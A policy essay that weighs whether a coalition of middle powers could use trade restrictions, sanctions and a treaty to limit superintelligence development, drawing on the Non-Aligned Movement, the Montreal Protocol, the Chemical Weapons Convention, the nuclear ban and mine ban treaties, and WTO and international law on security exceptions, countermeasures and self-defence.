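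The US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 was an early test of whether middle powers could act together. They produced no common response, as Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* points out. Germany, France and the UK jointly condemned Iran's counter-strikes, and Canada issued its own statement.

### More weight, and a different fear

Dye's essay acknowledges the objection that today's middle powers are much stronger than the Movement ever was. They have leading universities, advanced armed forces and a large share of the world's financial capital. Countries other than the United States and China together produce more than half of world GDP. The Movement had to ask the superpowers for concessions, whereas the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have things that both the United States and China need.

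But this strength is unevenly spread, and it gives the strongest countries more to lose. Economic weight makes a sanctions bloc possible, but it doesn't give members a reason to use that weight against the United States. In the same GMF collection, Sharinee Jagtiani notes that many middle powers with important technology have already joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains.

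Dye says that the Movement's shared ideas and interests faded as new leaders replaced the liberation generation. Yet Draguljić and Anspach find that voting cohesion in the G77, whose membership overlaps with the Movement's, was lowest in the 1960s, when anti-colonial leaders were most prominent. It rose until the 1980s and then stayed roughly level. Shared ideas were enough for symbolic votes long after Nehru and Nasser had died, but they did not secure much help for India in 1962 or a common vote on Iran. If shared ideas never supported action that required sacrifice, lacking them would handicap a sanctions bloc less than Dye implies. Such a bloc would need binding duties, a way to share losses, and a reason to accept both.

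Fear of AI could unite countries that anti-colonialism could not, such as France and Algeria, because governments that disagree about history could still share a wish to survive.

In other ways, fear of AI is a weaker bond than anti-colonialism was. Members of the Movement had lived under colonial rule, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and governments disagree about whether one is likely. Most members also lost very little by opposing colonialism, while some would lose a great deal from an embargo on AI suppliers. Fear of nuclear war was just as widespread in 1961, and the Movement appealed to both superpowers without penalizing either.

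Fear of dependence on foreign AI may be more useful to a coalition than fear of extinction. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have all published AI policies since January 2025 that describe dependence on American technology companies as a threat, according to the Oxford Political Review article. Their concern about who controls AI is close to the Movement's old objection to great-power domination. A coalition could tell these governments that superintelligence would make such dependence permanent. That argument might persuade governments that regard human extinction as science fiction, and it would give former colonies and European countries a common grievance. But a government worried about control may prefer building its own AI to limiting everyone's, and may also object to foreign inspectors.

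### What an AI bloc could copy

The Movement's breadth would be worth copying because it helped members keep subjects on the UN's agenda. Regular meetings also let small delegations learn what they are voting on. The diplomats in Draguljić and Anspach's study say that governments support one another's priorities because they expect support in return. An African government with little interest in superintelligence might enforce controls on smuggled chips if richer members helped it with debt or access to computing power. Such bargains would last longer if the same countries met often on many subjects.

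The Movement's decision rules would not work for an AI bloc, which would need a treaty, permanent inspectors, and a voting rule that prevented one reluctant government from blocking decisions. The bloc could not let members record reservations about the sanctions. It would also need looser rules on alliances than the Movement's, with neutrality defined as applying the same limits to the United States and China rather than having no ties to either.

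A wide forum with a smaller treaty inside it could combine the two. Any country could join the forum, discuss the dangers and endorse the red lines. Only treaty members would have to impose sanctions, and they would share the compensation fund and any joint computing centres. Oxford Political Review recommends a similar "nested" arrangement for middle powers in general, because countries with different values can still cooperate on particular subjects.

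This design would keep a cautious government in the forum from weakening the embargo, and countries could join the treaty as they became more worried. But they could also stay in the forum indefinitely and gain a reputation for caring about AI safety without giving anything up. To meet the 20% conditions, the smaller treaty would still need India or several other large developing countries to accept binding duties, which the Movement never asked of them.

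## Have other treaties moved powerful countries that stayed outside?

Governments have already tried both methods open to an AI bloc. In some treaties, members agreed not to trade certain goods with outsiders. In others, they banned a weapon without the great powers and hoped that disapproval would change their conduct. The treaties with trade bans were very successful, but the main producers had supported them from an early stage. Disapproval has changed how some outsiders treat landmines but has so far done little about nuclear weapons.

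### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and for cleaning electronics. The current text, UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. It also bars members from subsidising the export of CFC factories to non-members. The 1987 text, also published by UNEP, applied the export ban only to developing countries that had joined. Members extended it to all members in 1990.

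The rules also cover goods that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, but decided this was impractical because a circuit board cleaned with CFCs looks like any other. An AI agreement would have the same problem. Customs officers can stop a chip and regulators can block a chatbot, but nobody could reliably identify every foreign car or medicine designed with AI.

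A country that had not signed could still avoid the trade ban if the members agreed that it was fully complying. This exemption would suit Taiwan, which cut its CFC use without joining the Protocol.

Every country eventually joined, but it is hard to say how many did so because of the trade ban. Researchers often cite South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and joined in 1992, as an example. The ban's effect on China and India is less clear. Both had refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the richer members created a fund of $160 million, to rise to $240 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By then, substitutes for CFCs were also becoming available. The economist Scott Barrett considers the trade ban essential because it stopped production from moving to countries outside the Protocol. That is plausible, but members never had to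 maintain the ban against a large country determined to stay out.

The United States did not need the threat of trade restrictions to support the Montreal Protocol. It had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and pushed for strong limits in the negotiations. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported international limits from 1986. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing skin cancer. It estimated benefits of about $3.6 trillion if other countries also followed the Protocol. Few American officials would say that the benefits to the country of stopping frontier AI alone would similarly exceed the costs.

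Of the countries that the Protocol's members had to press, Russia came closest to being a powerful one, though it was already a member. In 1995 it admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports, and several governments then paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. Trade limits and money together got a nuclear-armed state to comply, but CFCs mattered little to its security.

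### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the weapons and sorts the chemicals used to make them into three lists, called schedules. Its trade rules depend on the list:

- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. Members may never supply them to non-members.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some industrial uses. Members have not been allowed to buy them from non-members or sell them to non-members since 2000.
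- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. Members may still sell them to non-members, but only with a written promise about how the buyer will use them.

The restrictions are thus weakest where a ban would cost exporters most. An AI coalition would need to place its strictest restrictions on the most valuable chips, because the most dangerous AI systems depend on them.

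The US Senate's vote on the Convention is the best evidence that such rules can influence a superpower. The treaty needed 65 ratifications to take effect. Hungary's, in October 1996, was the 65th, so the treaty would take effect the following April whether or not the United States had ratified it. Many Republican senators opposed ratification. The main American chemical industry association warned that staying out could put up to $600 million a year of exports at risk, and companies lobbied hard for the treaty. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

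This is a precedent for a treaty that penalised a hesitating superpower, but the United States needed little pressure. The $600 million, the industry's own estimate, equalled only about 1% of American chemical exports. More importantly, the United States had helped to write the Convention and signed it in 1993. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the country's chemical weapons in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to stop making them. The trade rules helped to settle an argument within a government whose leaders already wanted to join.

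The Convention now has more than 190 members. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out for security reasons despite the trade limits. Syria also stayed out until 2013, when it joined under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Trade limits were not enough to make Egypt or Syria join, so they would probably not be enough to make the United States or China give up a technology that both consider vital to their security.

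### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has no trade penalties and no nuclear-armed members. Governments adopted it in 2017, partly out of frustration with slow progress on disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it took effect in 2021. Members may not develop, test, make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together more than half the world's countries, according to the UN News report *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (allAfrica, 2026).

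Joining the nuclear weapons ban treaty changed little for most of its members, because they had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The countries that would have to change their policies have stayed away. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, were also absent. That group includes all the countries with the strongest AI chokepoints except Taiwan.

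The nuclear powers have also campaigned against the treaty. On the day governments adopted it, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. In October 2020, shortly before the treaty reached the 50 ratifications it needed, the US government wrote to countries that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw, but none did. This is mildly encouraging for a bloc, but those countries had no valuable exports to lose by staying in.

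The review conference adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Members agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund. In the declaration, they rejected nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy". They also expressed alarm that countries are relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

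No nuclear-armed state has yet changed its forces because of the treaty. Supporters can reasonably reply that five years is too short a test and that the treaty aims to change opinion first. They can also point to some pension funds and banks that have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons.

### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has a better record of influencing non-members. It bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Canada led the negotiations outside the usual UN disarmament forum, where the major military powers had refused to accept a complete ban. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

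More than 50 countries once produced these mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, lists only 12 countries outside the treaty that still make them or reserve the right to. Four of the 12 (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively producing or developing mines. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

The United States followed much of the Mine Ban Treaty without signing it. It has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991 and made none for decades after 1997. It stayed out mainly because it wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea. The international trade in mines also shrank to almost nothing, and several non-members announced they would not export them.

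The treaty cannot be the only cause of the change in American policy, because the United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, five years before governments adopted the treaty. The campaign against mines had begun by then and may have led to both. Mines were also becoming less useful to rich armies with better weapons. In late 2024, the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, contrary to its 2022 policy.

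In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the growing threat from Russia. Finland followed in April. All five formally withdrew, with the last withdrawal taking effect in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Finland is moving to restart landmine production.

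Not all of their armed forces had wanted to leave the treaty. According to Landmine Monitor, Latvia's military advised against it in January 2024, and Estonia's commander told parliament that December that the country had no need to withdraw. The politicians changed course within months anyway. Ukraine, a member already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although its terms do not allow this.

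The other members did not penalise any of these countries. At least 22 members expressed concern, but Landmine Monitor calls the overall reaction relatively muted. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) warned in November that new use, production and acquisition were undermining the ban.

Some countries are still joining the mine ban treaty. Lebanon joined in 2026, and the treaty's president welcomed this as a sign that protecting civilians still mattered (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times*, 2026). The treaty now binds 162 countries, down from 166 (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). The five that left border Russia or are near it, so they were among the members most likely to want mines in a war. AI limits might similarly last until a member felt directly threatened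 by a neighbour with better AI.

### Stigma and how to measure it

Campaigners attribute the changes in conduct by the United States and other countries that stayed outside mainly to *stigma*, disapproval strong enough to discourage an activity even where it is legal. A clear ban makes an activity easier to stigmatize, because journalists and voters can ask a government why it still does something that most countries have outlawed. Allies may refuse to join operations that involve the weapon. Investors and engineers may avoid the companies that make it, and officials who already dislike it gain an argument against colleagues who don't.

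UN votes are an easy but poor measure of stigma. In 1997, 142 countries voted for the General Assembly's resolution supporting the mine ban, none voted against and 18 abstained. In 2024, 173 voted for it, only Russia voted against and 14 abstained. Support in these votes had never been higher, but the 173 included all five countries that were about to leave the treaty.

Casualty counts are also a poor measure, because old mines keep killing people for decades. ABC News reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025, largely because civilians were returning home after the war.

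A better test would compare anti-personnel mines with a similar weapon that the treaty does not ban, such as mines meant for vehicles. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the number of non-member governments using anti-personnel mines before and after the treaty, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ the same for anti-vehicle mines. The estimated effect on anti-personnel mines is

(*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*V*₂ − *V*₁).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of governments using anti-personnel mines fell from 16 to 6, while the number using anti-vehicle mines fell from 16 to 12. The treaty and its campaign might explain the extra drop of six. The comparison would mislead if the later wars involved more tanks, or if the stigma had spread to anti-vehicle mines. It also would not separate the effect of the treaty from that of the campaign, which began earlier.

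A researcher could also study how governments respond to accusations. In 2025 Cambodia denied Thailand's accusations that it had laid mines, and in 2024 Ukraine told other members that it was investigating reports about its own forces. A denial suggests that the stigma persists, because governments rarely deny things they consider respectable. When a government openly announces new mine factories, the stigma has probably weakened there.

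AI in general would be harder to stigmatize because more than a billion people use it. Campaigners might do better with a narrower target, such as building superintelligence without proven means of control. Scher and colleagues mention that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and a scientific consensus that it is safe. But campaigners against mines could show people the victims, and superintelligence has none yet. Stigma would also affect China's government less than American companies, which have to recruit researchers, raise money and deal with pressure from voters.

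### The treaties compared

The table puts the proposed middle-power agreement beside the four treaties. The entries are judgements, except where they record membership or a rule.

| Treaty | Share of key production inside | Penalty on outsiders | Cost of complying | Ease of verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Most CFC production, from the start | No trade in CFCs or goods containing them | Low, once substitutes appeared | Fairly easy | All countries joined, CFC production almost ended |
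| Chemical Weapons Convention | The largest weapons stocks and most of the chemical industry | No trade in the more dangerous chemicals | Low for industry, high for destroying weapons | Moderate, with inspections | Members destroyed declared stocks, a few countries stayed out |
| Nuclear ban treaty | None | None | Almost none for members, very high for nuclear powers | Hard | No nuclear-armed state joined |
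| Mine Ban Treaty | Many former producers, but not the largest military powers | None | Low for most, higher near Russia | Moderate | Fewer producers and little trade, but five exits |
| Middle-power AI agreement | Little frontier AI, but possibly most chipmaking inputs | No trade in AI hardware, software or services, then wider sanctions | High for members, very high for superpowers | Chips fairly easy to count, their use hard to check | Untried |

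The first entry for AI is unusual because the coalition could control what developers need while outsiders controlled the finished product. Members of the Montreal Protocol had most of the CFCs and most of the companies developing substitutes, so an outsider lost access to both. In AI, the Netherlands could withhold machines from American chipmakers' suppliers, but the United States could withhold its models from the Dutch. The entry also depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan signing. Without them, the coalition's share would be closer to that of the nuclear ban treaty.

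The penalty on outsiders would be broader than in any of the four treaties, so it would put more pressure on a superpower but also cost members more to maintain. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up trade with outsiders in only one group of chemicals and the goods containing them, and they could usually buy the same goods from one another.

By complying with an AI treaty, members would lose trade and the superpowers would give up a possible route to lasting dominance. An American company that stopped making CFCs could sell a replacement, often at a profit. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a safer system that was just as useful, but researchers don't yet know how to make superintelligence safe.

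Verification is the most favourable entry. Scher and colleagues argue that it is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. However, the coalition would have no right to inspect those chips in the United States or China. Unlike CFCs, which spread through the atmosphere, a secret training run leaves no trace in the air for scientists to detect from outside the country. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one CFC, and later found that much of it came from eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

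### From CFCs to AI chips

Proponents of the middle-power agreement cite earlier treaties as precedents for its trade restrictions. These treaties are sound precedents for the legal form, because governments have already agreed to treat non-members differently, listed the goods they would stop trading, and set dates for each step. The Montreal Protocol treats a country as a non-member only for the chemicals whose limits it has not accepted. An AI agreement could copy this, so that a country that accepted limits on training but not on research would lose only some of its trade. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* suggests that members of a future plastics treaty also consider trade restrictions, by banning plastic imports from non-members to discourage free-riding.

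The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence that a treaty could move a superpower, because it could hardly have taken effect without the United States and Europe. It needed at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. A similar rule for AI might require members to have two-thirds of the world's computing power, a threshold that all countries except the United States could not reach together. The middle-power agreement has to use GDP and population instead because its members lack most of the computing power it would limit.

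Trade penalties in these treaties mostly brought in smaller or reluctant countries after the main producers had committed. That supports Scher and colleagues' expectation that nearly all countries would follow if the United States and China agreed first. It is much weaker evidence that a coalition without those two could get them to join.

The Senate vote of 1997 suggests that the coalition's penalties could serve a more modest purpose, which is to help win Senate approval for a treaty an American president has already signed. Suppose the Senate hesitated to approve a treaty with China to limit AI. If other countries had already agreed to stop selling chipmaking machines to non-members on a fixed date, American chip companies would have a strong reason to lobby for approval, as chemical companies did in 1997. The coalition would then need to sway only a few senators, without having to change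 the government's ambitions.

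## Would the sanctions be lawful, and would likely members accept them?

Customary international law does not oblige countries to trade with one another. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention, but found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries. An AI coalition would have the same problem, because its likely members have made many trade promises to the United States and China. They would need a legal exception for their export bans. The harsher penalties in the middle-power agreement would be more difficult to justify, and acting on the claimed right to use force would almost certainly be illegal. Many governments in the Non-Aligned Movement would object even to lawful sanctions.

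### Trade rules and the security exception

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade in goods between members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It prohibits most bans and quotas on imports and exports, and requires members to treat every other member as well as the most favoured one. A Dutch order to stop selling chipmaking machines to certain countries would break both rules. Limits on foreign AI services would fall under a separate agreement, under which each country's duties depend partly on which markets it has promised to open.

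GATT's Article XXI contains an exception for security. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action

- relates to nuclear materials
- relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that supply armed forces
- takes place during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

Governments long avoided asking the WTO to rule on this exception, a habit that *Security Exception in WTO Law* calls a "culture of restraint". This restraint ended with a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. From January 2016, Russia stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the Ukrainian-Russian border. Russia argued that a WTO panel had no power to review a security measure, but the panel rejected that argument in April 2019. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, describes this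 as the first WTO review of the exception.

The panel ruled that it would decide for itself whether there was a war or emergency. An emergency could include heightened tension or general instability, but not an ordinary political or economic dispute. The government using the exception could choose which security interests to protect, as long as it did so in good faith, and could judge what was necessary, as long as the measure had a plausible connection to those interests. Russia won easily. The panel's evidence of an emergency included a General Assembly resolution recognising an armed conflict between the two countries.

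An AI coalition could plausibly call human survival an essential security interest, but it would have more trouble proving an emergency. In December 2022, two WTO panels rejected American security claims over steel tariffs and over labels on goods from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong panel said an emergency meant something close to a breakdown in relations. That would be hard to show between the Netherlands and the United States, which are military allies. The coalition would also restrict trade with every non-member, and Japan, for example, would struggle to show an emergency in its relations with Peru.

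The United States has, perhaps unintentionally, offered the coalition a better defence. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), it asks members to agree on an official interpretation of the security exception. According to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), WTO adjudicators would simply note that a member had invoked the exception and "would not review that invocation". Under this interpretation, the Netherlands could cut off American customers for security reasons and no WTO panel could review its decision.

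*The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, by the American law firm Akin Gump, describes the United States as largely alone in this view. Naidu's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026), written for the South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, objects that the view would shield industrial policy in a way most of those countries could not use. A coalition that adopted the American reading could therefore annoy the governments it hoped to recruit.

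A ruling against the coalition might have little effect anyway. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019. The United States has blocked new appointments 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses a case can appeal to the empty body and leave the ruling unresolved. Naidu notes that the United States did this after losing a case about clean-energy subsidies.

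The coalition could do the same if the United States sued it, but a case brought by China would be harder to avoid. The EU, the UK, Japan, Canada, Australia and Brazil have joined China in a substitute system for appeals, so China could win a final ruling against them. If they ignored the ruling, China could win permission to raise its tariffs on their goods.

### Countermeasures by countries that nobody has injured

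Some penalties, such as freezing a central bank's reserves, could break obligations unrelated to trade. A government may be able to justify such a penalty as a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act that responds to another state's earlier breach of the law. The main statement of the rules is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to make the target comply with the law, be proportionate to the injury, and end once the target complies. The government must normally first ask the target to comply and offer to negotiate, and it may not use force.

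The Commission clearly accepted countermeasures by an injured state, but was much less clear about countermeasures by states that were not injured. States owe some duties to the whole world, such as the duty not to commit genocide, so any state may demand that a breach stop. An earlier draft would also have let any state respond with countermeasures. Several governments objected, and the final Article 54 preserves only a right to take "lawful measures", without settling whether these include countermeasures.

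Practice since then has not settled the question either. The European Community banned Argentine imports in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and in 1986 the United States ended South African Airways' landing rights despite an aviation treaty. The freeze on Russia's reserves in 2022 is the largest recent example. Supporters argue that such cases have made these countermeasures lawful, and that otherwise nobody could enforce duties owed to everyone. Sceptics reply that Western governments took most of the measures and often didn't describe them as countermeasures. They also worry that powerful states would appoint themselves the world's police.

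Even the permissive view would help the coalition only if the target had already broken a legal duty. A treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it, so a superpower outside the agreement would not break the law just by crossing the coalition's red lines.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The best candidate for an existing duty is the rule that a state must not let activities on its territory cause serious harm in other countries. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in Washington State caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia. The ICJ has since described the rule as a duty of *due diligence*, which requires a state to take reasonable care but not to guarantee that no harm will occur.

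The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which fits the usual argument about superintelligence well. They would require a government to authorise such an activity in advance, assess the risk, and notify countries that might be harmed. But they apply only to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. That might include a pandemic from a pathogen that an AI system designed, but probably not the loss of political independence that middle powers also fear.

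In July 2025 the ICJ advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, that they owe it to the whole world, and that they can breach it by failing to regulate private companies. A lawyer could make a similar argument about AI developers, but it would be weaker because climate scientists broadly agree about the danger and AI researchers do not.

A superpower could also comply without giving up its AI programme. If it licensed its developers, made them test their models, and consulted other governments, it could claim to have taken reasonable care. The coalition would have a stronger case against a government that permitted secret training without any risk assessment. But countermeasures would have to end once that government took proper precautions, even if its companies were still building superintelligence.

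The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI. The Non-Aligned Movement encourages UN bodies to seek such opinions, and the Assembly agreed by consensus to request one on climate change. However, the court took more than two years to answer that request, and its opinion was not binding.

### The self-defence claim

The middle-power agreement would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. The main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". The United States or China could veto any authorisation, so the coalition would have to rely on self-defence.

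The clause reflects an expectation that AI won't produce a stable balance like nuclear deterrence. Two nuclear powers can deter each other because each could strike back after an attack. But if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI, countries that waited to be attacked before acting might no longer be able to defend themselves. An early version of MIRI's treaty article similarly argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

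Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. Some read Article 51 literally and require an attack to have started. Others accept action against an imminent attack, usually citing a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 for supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, argued that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Very few accept force against a danger that might develop later. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, saying it was preventing a future nuclear weapon, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

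The clause's best defence is a newer argument that a threat can be imminent if a government is about to lose its last chance to stop it. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, listed this among several relevant factors in 2012. But he also listed the probability of an attack, and a training run is not evidence that anyone plans one. No state intends an attack if the fear is that developers will lose control of their AI. If the fear is instead that the winner will dominate everyone else, the closest comparison is building a powerful weapon, which international law does not generally treat as an armed attack.

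Members could not solve this problem by agreeing on a new definition, because Article 103 of the UN Charter makes their duties under the Charter override those under any other treaty. A member might consent in advance to action on its own territory, but it could not consent on behalf of the United States or China.

The political objection is at least as serious, because the clause would raise the risk of war between nuclear powers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is already likely to increase that risk, since a rival that fears losing has a reason to attack first. The clause would add a legal argument, which either China or the United States could cite when striking the other's data centres, whether or not the coalition approved.

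Members would also be threatening countries that could destroy them. Among the likely members, only the UK, France and India have nuclear weapons, and none of them could safely bomb a Chinese or American data centre. Supporters might reply that clear red lines would make conflict less likely by showing each side what to avoid. But red lines work better for missiles, which satellites can count, than for software research, where a mistaken accusation could start the war that the clause was meant to prevent.

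Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which both rivals would prefer mutual restraint but each fears that the other will cheat. If they are right, inspections would help more than threats of attack. The coalition could drop the self-defence clause and keep its trade rules, losing only a threat that few people would believe.

### The Movement's rejection of sanctions

A bloc modelled on the Non-Aligned Movement would face a further obstacle, because the Movement has for decades condemned *unilateral coercive measures*, the UN term for sanctions imposed without Security Council approval. The term usually includes EU sanctions, so it can apply to countries acting together.

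The Non-Aligned Movement's *Final Document* (2024), from the Kampala summit, commits members to "refrain from recognizing, adopting or implementing" such measures against Non-Aligned countries. Neither the United States nor China is a member, so sanctions on them would not necessarily break this pledge. But the proposed trade restrictions would also apply to any Non-Aligned country that stayed outside the AI agreement. The document also condemns unilateral trade measures by one state against another if they violate international law, without limiting this to measures against members.

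Other passages in the same text conflict with the rest of the plan. The Non-Aligned Movement opposes "unilateral evaluation and certification of the conduct of States" as a way of applying pressure, and a targeted government might describe the coalition's inspections in those terms. The Movement also rejects doctrines of pre-emptive attack and insists that Article 51 "should not be re-written or re-interpreted".

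Many members formed these views as targets of sanctions. The United States, Britain and France froze Egyptian assets after Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. Cuba has been under an American embargo since the early 1960s. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 extended the pressure to foreign companies by letting Americans sue those that used property Cuba had confiscated. This year a US fuel embargo worsened Cuba's severe energy crisis, according to Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026).

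Security Council approval does not fully remove the objection. UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s caused such hardship that two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian programme there resigned in protest. In the Kampala text, the Movement expresses dismay at the harm to civilians even from Council-authorised sanctions. The Movement supported sanctions on apartheid South Africa, so its members do not oppose every embargo, but those sanctions had broad UN backing and their target had few defenders.

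China has a strong interest in defending this position. On 1 October 2026 it delivered a joint statement for 28 countries, including Egypt and Iran, demanding an end to all unilateral coercive measures, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026). The statement also criticised "over-compliance", where banks and companies refuse legal business for fear of penalties. China could easily use the same language against an AI embargo, even though it used rare-earth controls itself in 2025.

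The table compares recent votes on sanctions in the General Assembly and its committees. The most recent vote on Cuba was on 28 October 2026.

| Subject | Date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the Cuba embargo | 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| A UN day against unilateral coercive measures | June 2025 | 116 | 51 | 6 |
| Ending the Cuba embargo | October 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| Economic coercion of developing countries (committee vote) | November 2025 | 123 | 15 | 39 |
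| Ending the Cuba embargo | October 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

Global Issues reports that support for Cuba fell by 57 votes in two years, to its lowest level in two decades. Votes against rose by only 15, while abstentions rose by 24 and the number of countries not voting rose by 18. Governments may mind sanctions less than they did, or more of them may be afraid to vote against the United States. If fear is the reason, that is bad news for a coalition that would ask them to do something much riskier.

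The vote on the UN day is a better test of attitudes to sanctions in general, because it was not about one country. Western governments cast most of the 51 votes against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*. The countries that control most of the chipmaking chokepoints therefore want to keep the right to impose sanctions, while most of the countries that could supply the coalition's population want to restrict it.

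### Ways round the objection

The coalition could present its restrictions as ordinary treaty rules instead of punishment. Members would stop trading certain chips with all non-members from a fixed date, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. Nobody has successfully challenged an environmental treaty's trade restrictions at the WTO. In 2001 its Appellate Body accepted American limits on shrimp imports meant to protect sea turtles, but only after the United States had made its rules more flexible and negotiated seriously with the exporters. An AI coalition would have a better case if it also negotiated seriously, kept its rules flexible and exempted non-members that met its standards.

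A closer precedent is the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds. Its participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside it, and in 2003 the WTO waived its rules to allow this. But the United States supported the Kimberley Process. It would probably oppose a waiver for an embargo on itself, and WTO members normally decide by consensus.

Treaty rules would also be easier for the Movement to accept, though acceptance isn't guaranteed. The Kampala text opposes using multilateral agreements to spread the content of certain countries' extraterritorial laws, and a treaty that copied America's chip export rules might appear to do that. The exemption for countries that comply without joining would also help, since it would protect a Non-Aligned country from sanctions if it has no dangerous AI projects but doesn't want to sign.

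The coalition could also seek the General Assembly's endorsement, as opponents of apartheid did in 1962. A resolution would weaken the charge that the coalition was acting on its own authority, and it might help to prove an emergency, as the resolution on Ukraine did in Russia's case. But it would not make sanctions compulsory or override WTO rules.

A call for sanctions may not win enough votes in the UN General Assembly. On 25 November 2026, an Assembly committee approved a mild Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That is only 58% of the votes for and against, and recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds in the full Assembly. The opponents included Japan, Canada and Norway, and the EU objected too. Many of their complaints were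 about procedure, so a text from different sponsors could do better, but a call for sanctions would be far more controversial.

A wide forum with a smaller sanctions treaty inside it would also avoid much of the objection, because Non-Aligned governments could join the forum without abandoning their position. MIRI argues that limits on superintelligence can work without worldwide membership if the participants control advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. The countries that control these chokepoints could impose the sanctions. India or Indonesia could help by licensing chip exports under their own laws, without endorsing sanctions.

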